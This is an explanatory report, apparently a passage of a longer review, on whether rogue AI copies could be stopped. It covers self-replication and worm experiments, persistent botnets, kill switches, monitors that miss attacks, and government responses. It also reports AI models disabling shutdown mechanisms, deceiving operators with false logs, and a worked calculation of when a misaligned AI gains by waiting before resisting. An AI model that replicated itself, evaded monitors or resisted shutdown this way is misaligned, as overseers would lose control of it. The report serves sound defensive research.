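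The institute nevertheless thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Its tasks are simplified, and in a real escape a model would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. A system with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would have a 0.6⁴, or about 13%, chance of passing them all. That chance would be higher if the system could easily retry failed stages, and lower if defenders were alert.

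### Testing the whole sequence

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade Research, tested the steps together. They placed an agent on one machine and directed it to another machine, where they had planted a security flaw. The agent had to break in, copy a model and its software across, and start the model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded in 16 of 48. It ran on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, compared with 2 of 36 for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. Their scores therefore measure skill at breaking in and setting up a copy.

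In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. Each transfer exploited a different security flaw, and all three took a total of 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

Repeated trials show that such a chain can easily break. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first machine, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If the steps are independent and failed steps are not retried, about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three.

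Replicating on the defended internet is much harder than in this test. The targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and the researchers gave the agent each target's address. Every target also had chips capable of running the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding servers with such chips that are also reachable and badly protected, but they did not test this at scale.

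### A worm on an isolated network

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to devise an attack for each machine it targets.

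Researchers released a worm driven by an AI model 15 times on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines and let it run for a week each time. On average, it installed working copies on 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed. The worm also exploited flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Once it had the published information, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on the three machines with such flaws. Fixing a known list of flaws would therefore protect less well against this worm than against an ordinary one.

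The network was still easy to attack, because every machine had at least one planted flaw and could be reached from every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the machines, which would give defenders time to respond. But the test understates the threat in one respect, because the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide.

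The researchers also supplied the model from a shared pool of chips during the main runs, so the worm could spread without getting a model to work on captured hardware. In a separate test, it got a model working there in 22 of 32 attempts.

Copies of an AI may be widely dispersed and still depend on a small number of computers. Guan and colleagues conclude that defenders could not halt the worm by removing any single point of control, which is true of its design. But only five machines in the network were intended to have AI chips, and copies on the other 28 had to send their requests to a machine that could run the model. Defenders who disconnected every machine running the model would therefore disable the other copies too.

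### Would a system copy itself without being told to?

Both groups of researchers instructed their systems to spread. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory instead told an agent to keep its service available to users, then had an automatic process repeatedly shut down the running copies. To escape the shutdowns, the agent had to set up a new, separate service that the process did not target.

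Of the 21 model variants, 14 never escaped. The highest escape rate was 70%, for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of the others launched more copies inside the shrinking service, which accomplished nothing.

The experiment shows that an ordinary instruction to keep something running can lead to unrequested replication. It doesn't show that the models have a drive to survive, because the instruction gave them a reason to act. It also resembles the defended internet less than the other experiments do. The agents already had permission to start new services, so they didn't need to break into anything, and an administrator could have deleted the copies.

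Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests. This is somewhat reassuring about systems acting on their own initiative, but less so about open-weight models, because a person can instruct one to replicate with a one-sentence prompt.

### How Conficker outlasted the effort to remove it

Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, shows what happens when nobody can reach all the owners. It appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, but a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. That year a group of companies and researchers took over the internet addresses through which infected machines received instructions. This mostly cut the worm off from its makers, who later abandoned it.

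Infections nevertheless kept rising in many countries until around the end of 2010. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the takeover. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

Several governments and industry bodies had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no effect of these centres on how quickly the Conficker worm was removed. Two North American internet providers told them that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and that others were soon reinfected. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on.

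More forceful action can work faster. In 2011, the FBI began deleting another malicious program, Coreflood, from infected computers, with permission from the courts and the computers' owners. Infections fell by about 90% in the United States and 75% worldwide.

A more recent case suggests that some populations may not decline at all. Mozi is a program that infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, which pass it directly to one another. In late 2023, either its makers or the Chinese authorities sent out an update meant to kill it. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports an average of 12,501 infected devices a day nearly two years later, roughly as many as earlier studies had found. The program had not changed in years, and nobody appeared to be maintaining it.

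Half of the infections that Mohammed and colleagues tracked in the Mozi botnet lasted less than about ten hours, yet the total stayed fairly steady, so each infection must have produced about one replacement on average. Cleaning devices one at a time does little good in these conditions, because vulnerable ones are always available. However, the researchers also found 83 devices that stayed active throughout and appeared in the contact lists of 71% of the others. Removing those 83 might break up the network.

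Conficker and Mozi are imperfect guides to a rogue AI. They are tiny programs that run on cheap devices, where the owners barely notice them, whereas a large AI model occupies expensive chips that the owner probably wants to use. Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because it had become harmless, and they would presumably take a dangerous AI more seriously. But Conficker and Mozi persisted even though they could not change their behaviour when people began removing them, and an AI system might adapt.

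### What limits a rogue population

The need for chips is the most important limit. The table below gives the approximate cost of running continuously at the rental prices that Air and colleagues quote. The last row applies the same prices to Kimi K3, again compressed to four bits per weight.

| Size of model | Chips for one copy | One copy for a year | 10,000 copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
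| 27 billion weights | One A100 | $9,000–18,000 | $90–180 million |
| 122 billion weights | Two H100s | $44,000–70,000 | $440–700 million |
| 2.8 trillion weights | About 18 H100s | $390,000–630,000 | $3.9–6.3 billion |

A single copy of a small model could pay for its computing with a modest online fraud. Ten thousand copies of the largest model would need the income of a big company, and they would have to spend it with cloud providers that keep records of their customers. Copies could avoid this expense by hijacking other people's chips, but the owners could notice the unexplained activity.

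Copying also leaves traces. Moving the 122-billion-weight model, which takes up about 119 gigabytes, produces a large file transfer followed by heavy use of the chips. Such activity is normal at AI companies, so copying is harder to detect in the places with the most suitable hardware. Air and colleagues note that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while a typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder.

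That comparison makes the threat sound worse than it is, because the number of machines the copies could break into matters more than how fast a copy can install itself. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become almost 17 million within a day, close to the 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. A real population would run out of machines it could break into long before then.

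Defenders can also use AI. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them. Liu and colleagues report that setting an attacking AI against a defending one raised the success rate of repairs by more than 30%. The leading companies' models are also several months ahead of the open-weight models that a rogue population would most easily obtain. But these advantages protect only the machines whose owners use them, and Conficker survived on the machines of people who ignored warnings.

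One hidden copy of a freely available model may not matter much, because criminals can already use the same model to do roughly what the copy can do. The danger is greater if the copy has abilities that nobody has prepared for, or if it can become more capable later. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its host, although nobody had suggested this. A surviving agent could similarly replace its model with a newer one whenever a developer released one. Responders would then have to remove the agent's software, instructions and stolen access, because deleting one set of weights would not be enough.

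### When removal falls behind

Whether ordinary policing can remove a population of AI copies depends on how fast the copies replace those that are removed. Let b be the average number of new working copies that each copy makes in a day, and L the average number of days before somebody removes it. Each copy then leaves, on average, R = b × L successors. If R stays below 1, the population dies out, though perhaps slowly. If R is above 1, the population grows until it runs short of machines or money.

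If defenders take ten days to remove a copy, it has to reproduce once in that time to replace itself. At the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved against undefended machines, it would need to find about three suitable targets, meaning reachable servers with a security flaw and enough spare chips. If real defences reduced its success rate to 1%, it would need to find 100. If defenders also removed it within a day, it would have to find all 100 in that day. None of these experiments measured how many such servers exist.

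A population can replace its losses and still be only a nuisance. The Mozi botnet, with about 12,500 devices, is an example. An AI population would be beyond removal only if it kept R at 1 or more against the strongest measures people were prepared to take, including any emergency powers governments used, and retained enough computing power to do serious harm. Dormant copies would make removal harder, since a few could restart the spread after defenders relaxed.

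No experiment so far has come close to showing that copies of a dangerous AI could not be shut down. The small models that have replicated are cheap to run and might persist as the Mozi botnet has, but they have replicated only against weak targets. The largest models would do more damage, but they need racks of expensive chips that people can find and unplug. This would change if a much more dangerous model could run on a gaming computer. Qwen3.6-27B is small enough for the best consumer graphics cards, so some people already own hardware that could host a more dangerous model of that size.

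## What could governments do against an AI spread across the world?

If a dangerous AI were copying itself faster than people could remove the copies, governments might look for a way to attack every copy at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools built to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer is a scientist at RAND, an American policy research organisation.

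Vermeer chose these options because they could have worldwide reach and the United States might be able to use them alone at short notice. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and anything that would need long negotiations with other countries. It assumes the worst kind of incident, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and officials already know that it threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer concluded that none of the options is likely to work reliably. But this conclusion applies to one country improvising in an emergency, and governments that had prepared together might do better.

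### An electromagnetic pulse

Governments could detonate a nuclear weapon in space to try to wreck the computers running the AI, or the power supply they need. The explosion produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground, which can disrupt or destroy electronics.

Vermeer estimated how many weapons this would take. One detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering all of it would take about 1,500 detonations. Covering a tenth, a share chosen only for illustration, would take about 150. Fewer would be needed if weaker pulses were enough or if the AI were confined to a few known data centres, though in the second case the authorities could cut the power to those buildings instead.

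Even 150 detonations might leave most of the AI's hardware working. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse inside about tenfold, and concrete and masonry also give significant protection. Buildings that house large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Vermeer thinks nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

Power lines are more exposed to an electromagnetic pulse than computers are, because long wires pick up more of it. An attack might therefore black out hospitals and water pumps while a shielded data centre kept running on its own generators. Vermeer argues that the pulse would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to keep fighting. If the AI recovered from backups, people would have destroyed the communications and computers they needed to respond.

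Other nuclear powers might also retaliate. American warheads launched to cripple a foreign country's infrastructure would look to them like the start of a nuclear war, unless the United States had convinced them otherwise beforehand. Stopping an AI that threatened humanity might justify enormous damage, but it would hardly justify risking a nuclear war that threatened humanity just as much.

### Shutting down the internet

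Governments could shut down the internet to try to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. A shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the industrial systems that run critical infrastructure.

The internet has no central switch. The closest thing may be the system that translates names, such as a company's web address, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root name servers at the top of this system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers the root servers an easier target than the rest of the internet. But many other computers keep temporary copies of the records, so most lookups would probably still work for about a day after the servers were shut down. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses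 directly, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.

Governments could instead order the large backbone networks to stop directing traffic. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but the United States would need to control companies around the world, many of them outside its jurisdiction. The AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

Physically disconnecting everything would be harder still. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites, and more than 600 undersea cables were active or planned in early 2025. A few exchange points carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, so losing them would cause severe disruption, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work. Vermeer thinks complete physical disconnection would be impossible in the time available.

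Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. A copy with its own chips could keep running on an isolated machine, and people would have to find it without the internet. The shutdown would work better against copies that depend on distant hardware, as most of those in Guan and colleagues' worm experiment did.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool that governments might release. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto new machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search infected machines for the rogue AI and remove it. Both would have to break into other people's computers, so a government would in effect be releasing a worm on purpose.

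Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, though still highly speculative. A government could run its hunter on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find hardware wherever it could and get past each machine's defences. This advantage might make up for restrictions on what the hunter may do.

The hunter would be hard to control. If its makers restrict it heavily, it may lose to a rogue AI that has no restrictions, but if they give it the same freedom, they may create a second rogue AI. Digital vermin pose a similar problem. A built-in off switch would let people remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

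These tools spread over networks, so a government would have to release them before shutting down the internet. Vermeer suggests following this order and using the electromagnetic pulse only if everything else fails.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, developed a broader response scheme that starts with much smaller measures. It treats accidents differently from attacks by an AI deliberately resisting human control.

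In an accident, several AI systems might react to one another too quickly for people to follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. Because no system is trying to defeat the response, disconnecting the systems from one another may end the problem. Gruetzemacher recommends doing this with automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly once they understand what happened. If something disables a circuit breaker, the systems should disconnect by default.

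An AI adversary would adapt to whatever people do, and a quick reset would give it another chance. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes graduated escalation, in which progressively more senior officials authorise harsher measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that lifting it is safe. The mildest measures affect no more than one data centre. The next level includes closing cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. At the top level, governments would shut down power and industrial production, which would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water.

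Gruetzemacher's rule is to move up a level when the threatened damage is roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause. This threshold is too low if officials are unsure about the threat or the remedy. Ignoring other options, a measure is worth taking when p × e × D is greater than C, where p is the probability that the warning is correct, D is the damage the AI would do if left alone, e is the fraction of D that the measure would prevent, and C is the damage the measure would cause. Suppose that cutting a country's networks would cost $1 trillion and prevent half the damage, and that the warning has a one in four chance of being correct. The threatened damage would then have to exceed $8 trillion. Evidence that raised the chance to one in two would lower that threshold to $4 trillion, as would a measure that prevented all the damage.

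If officials lift containment before neutralisation is complete, the world faces the same threat as before, plus the damage done by the shutdown. The AI may also have learned from its failure. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments begin to lift the restrictions.

The scheme offers few proven ways to neutralise the AI. Hunter/killer AIs might help, and Gruetzemacher thinks they suit neutralisation better than containment, which has to work faster. The surest method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the networks and computers. Gruetzemacher doubts that any society would do this unless the AI had already caused near-existential damage.

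The scheme does not cover how officials would detect an incident or verify what kind it was, although the choice between a circuit breaker and escalation depends on that. It also includes little on how countries would coordinate. Gruetzemacher acknowledges both gaps.

### Cutting the power to one building

Local measures should be much easier than global ones, but they can also fail. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both quickly and legally cut the electricity to a rogue AI running on identifiable hardware.

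In their example, a company licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the company false activity logs, so nobody there notices. The original developer does not control the adapted agent or its hardware, so it cannot switch the agent off.

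Colgan and colleagues describe six steps that people could try against an AI that has spread across the world. Cutting grid power comes last because it would do the most harm and is the least precise.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
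| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer does not control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet companies and data centre operator | Officials miss a connection, or their legal powers prove unsuitable |
| Cut grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

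If the companies refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court, which takes time. Cutting data centres off from the grid might then achieve little, because on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. An AI could also cause several of these failures at once by deceiving its operators or taking over the computers that carry shutdown orders.

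The legal obstacles might disappear quickly in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with a moderately dangerous system, for which officials would still have to follow ordinary procedures. They also assume that the AI cannot quickly move elsewhere. If it can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

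### Kill switches in 2026

A kill switch is any mechanism that lets people quickly stop an AI system or block what it is doing. It may act on a single chip, a user's account, a network connection or an entire data centre. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* that an organisation other than the developer may have technical control of the switch. Officials therefore need to know where the incident comes from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call.

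Some companies have begun to build such systems. According to Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI changed its procedures after a 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic.

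Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets a customer stop one request, one agent or, in an emergency, everything on a company's account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs. This should work against an agent that uses only the accounts its owner gave it, but less well against one that has secretly created others, as in Colgan and colleagues' example.

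A switch helps only if someone knows when to press it. Axios also describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught 12 on some runs, and caught only 8 every time. Anthropic had specially designed the attacks, so these figures do not measure the detection rate in ordinary use, but they suggest that a capable system could sometimes act without triggering the alarm.

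The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make such switches compulsory for companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and the order would stay in force during an appeal. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

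The federal government has already stopped hosted models without such a law. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, says that an export control directive on 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, after officials decided that their safeguards against catastrophic cyberattacks were inadequate. Lieu argues that this supports the bill, because officials had to improvise with a trade rule that offered no intermediate measures. The episode also shows that a government can act quickly when an identifiable company runs the model and obeys.

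Neither the bill nor the companies' switches would do much about copies that have escaped. The bill applies to companies that operate AI systems, but an escaped copy may run on the machines of people who don't know it is there. The bill would also require a company to preserve the model's weights after a shutdown order. Investigators would need the weights to understand what went wrong, but someone would have to guard a working copy of a dangerous model.

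Other governments have been more cautious. California's governor issued an order in September 2026 that asks experts to consider a kill switch but does not yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use the switch, what it would shut off or when that would be justified. Even a well-designed switch would work only if someone were willing to order its use.

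### Chips that need a licence to run

Most of these measures require people to find the AI first. Chips that need regular authorisation to keep working could avoid this problem. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips with an operating licence built into the hardware. If licences expired regularly, a government could refuse to renew the licences of missing or stolen chips, and those chips would stop wherever they were, along with any AI hidden on them.

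Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank wants them to withstand sophisticated attempts to get around them. In 2025, however, MIRI's researchers found that chips able to limit their own use lacked even a functional prototype. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a version of the technology. Locking a chip against an ordinary customer is much easier than locking it against a government, or against an AI that is better at hacking than the chip's designers.

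Licensing would also take years to have its full effect. The millions of AI chips already in use would keep running without licences, and so would the gaming cards that can host smaller models. Every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate, since an AI could otherwise move to unlicensed hardware. The licensing authority would be an obvious target. An attacker could steal its keys to authorise forbidden chips, or block its messages to switch off legitimate ones.

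### Turning an impossible case into a costly one

Gruetzemacher proposes that governments list the ways an AI could make recovery impossible, then find a barrier against each one.

Suppose an AI could take over a country's robots and use them to protect and maintain its own power stations. People could no longer cut its electricity, and stopping the AI would be impossible. Now suppose every robot stops working unless it regularly receives a cryptographic authorisation from a site that people control. The AI could still seize the robots, and people might lose a great deal before the robots stopped, but the robots could not defend the power stations indefinitely. Physical shutoffs that no computer can override would then let people disconnect the stations.

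Gruetzemacher wants to remove the methods that are certain to work, so that the AI has to rely on riskier ones, such as persuading an employee to help it. Each riskier method gives people a chance to notice and respond. That chance may be small if the AI is very persuasive, and a single overlooked method could defeat the whole effort. Gruetzemacher would ask large groups of experts to compile the list and keep it updated, but does not know which organisation could manage this.

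*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that successful defences would also protect against a terrorist, a rogue state or an AI company trying to seize power with an obedient superintelligence. Even openly released models would no longer threaten human survival. These large benefits depend on the defences working against a superintelligence, and nobody can test that yet.

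Governments can also prepare for the damage their own response would do. Backup power and stockpiles of food and medicine would make shutting down networks or the grid less harmful. In the earlier example, if preparations reduced the cost of cutting a country's networks from $1 trillion to $500 billion, the threatened damage needed to justify it would fall from $8 trillion to $4 trillion. Leaders could then act earlier or on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher thinks such preparations might even deter an AI from attempting a takeover, since it would have more reason to expect people to carry out their threats.

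### What happened when people rehearsed it

RAND used a role-playing exercise called Robot Insurgency to test how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, held over two months from spring 2025, each with a different group. The 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts.

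In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

Their preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for war and deter a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately. They thought it would be very difficult to do both, so a wrong guess in the first hours could ruin the later response. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

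Participants also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but they did not know which machines those were or whether the government could do it. They asked for secure communications, backups for essential services, a private channel for talking to China about rogue AI, and a plan written before the crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

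Another exercise, held in Washington, ended even more pessimistically. It used *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI advances rapidly to superintelligence. According to one participant, the players were prominent AI thinkers and former officials. After an AI openly went rogue, they agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players thought they had lost, because it would probably find some way to regain power. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have helped them fight it.

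The players stopped with the AI in hiding and predicted that defeat rather than acting it out. Their prediction also depends on how much hardware a superintelligence needs. A dormant copy could survive on ordinary disks, but if running it took racks of specialised chips, it could do little while the servers remained unplugged. Their pessimism would be much more reasonable if the AI could run on a few ordinary computers.

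The design of such games strongly affects how they end. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes another game based on *AI 2027*, in which about a dozen people took assigned roles and dice helped to decide what happened. The person playing the AI had instructions to put the AI's survival ahead of humanity's interests. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises the scenario for giving the AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. A game that starts from this scenario may have the same bias.

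The outcomes are therefore almost no evidence of how likely a real response would be to fail. In Robot Insurgency, RAND's designers decided in advance that the agents would spread worldwide, and participants said they were pessimistic because of how far the agents had spread. Running the same scenario four times does not make that assumption more likely to be true.

The exercises are better evidence about how prepared people are. If experienced officials do not know which systems to disconnect or who could disconnect them during an exercise, they probably would not know in a real crisis either. The conflict between confronting China and seeking its help is also real, even though the attack was invented. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the scenario with some of the missing capabilities, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly, to find out which would help.

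## Could an AI gain enough power to prevent its own shutdown?

The designers of Robot Insurgency gave their rogue agents enough power to survive the first attempts to stop them. People who think a real AI system could acquire that much power usually argue in four steps:

1. AI systems become far more capable, perhaps within months.
2. At least one of them has a motive to avoid shutdown or retraining.
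3. It behaves well until resistance would succeed.
4. It gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out most of this reasoning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task.

To prevent its own shutdown, an AI needs only a motive to resist and a way of resisting that works. The motive could come from a person who orders it to resist. Its capabilities would not have to rise quickly, although a slow rise would give defenders more time to keep up. It would not have to hide anything if people noticed the danger and kept it running anyway. It would not need a decisive strategic advantage either, because an AI that controlled enough of a country's power grid could deter officials from switching it off even if it could not defeat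 them.

In *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates an AI's motives from its options. If an AI has no option with a non-trivial chance of leading to a takeover, its motives cannot cause one, so evidence that it has a motive does not show that it has the means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same rule to every step toward a catastrophe, and warns against treating exceptional performance on a test as proof of all the steps.

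### How fast capabilities are rising

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. If the trend continued, horizons would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, about 22 months later.

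METR's time horizon trend holds up well under reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Growth from 2 to 30 minutes therefore needed less real improvement than the same growth since.

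Success at long software tasks is less clear evidence that an AI could take power. Developers can train models on many of these tasks through trial and error because a computer can check the answers, but they can't train a model to take over a country that way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

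Real research tasks inside AI companies also seem to be harder for AI than the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what the same models managed at OpenAI and 41 times what they managed at Google. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses, but a great many would have to be impossible to explain a gap this large.

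These weaknesses may not last long if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning about causes and bottlenecks.

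Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra's range was 4 to 9 times the labour, which rose to roughly 10 after an allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times.

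Cotra concluded that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it might not compound, because under the same formula, quadrupling the original pace would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the original labour. A company could never hire that many researchers, but it might be able to run that many AI systems. Whether they would be useful depends on whether they have the kind of judgement that METR's staff found lacking.

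### The motive to avoid shutdown

A system that is off cannot finish its task, so staying on is useful for almost any goal, as are money, computing power and freedom from interference. A system could seek these things without fearing death or disliking people. But Sienicki and Sienicki stress that whether a system actually seeks them depends on how it works and what constraints it operates under.

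Some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. The models could keep working by disabling the shutdown mechanism, and some did so in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told not to interfere with it. Models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over a user's requests.

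Models may resist shutdown because they are confused about priorities. Google DeepMind researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and traced the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. When they told it plainly that complying with shutdown came first, the resistance vanished. Palisade then tried stricter wording on several models from 2025. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, this reduced the resistance but often did not eliminate it.

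Whether a system resists shutdown to survive or to finish a task matters little to the argument, but it does affect the remedy. Developers can probably train away a mistake about priorities, while a system with lasting aims of its own might learn to comply only during training. The experiments are good evidence that models can resist shutdown without being asked to, but weak evidence of a lasting motive, because the models acted within a single task and made little effort to hide what they did.

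### Waiting until resistance would succeed

Bostrom called the third step the treacherous turn. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, because open resistance would lead people to shut it down or retrain it. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating, perhaps with no warning. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence that a very capable system is trustworthy, since one that was waiting to turn would behave the same way.

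An AI that waits to resist shutdown may be retrained or replaced in the meantime, a risk that the argument for waiting often omits. Let p₁ be the chance that resistance would succeed now, p₂ the chance that it would succeed later, and q the chance that developers retrain or replace the system first. If failure and replacement are equally bad for the system's aims, it does better to wait only when (1 − q) × p₂ is greater than p₁. For example, if p₁ is 10%, p₂ is 60% and q is 90%, waiting gives the system a 6% chance of success, so it does better to act now.

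Companies replace their models every few months, so some misaligned systems might make early, clumsy attempts to gain power before they are replaced, and people could learn from those attempts. A system that expects its successor to share its aims would not have this reason to act early, because being replaced would not set those aims back.

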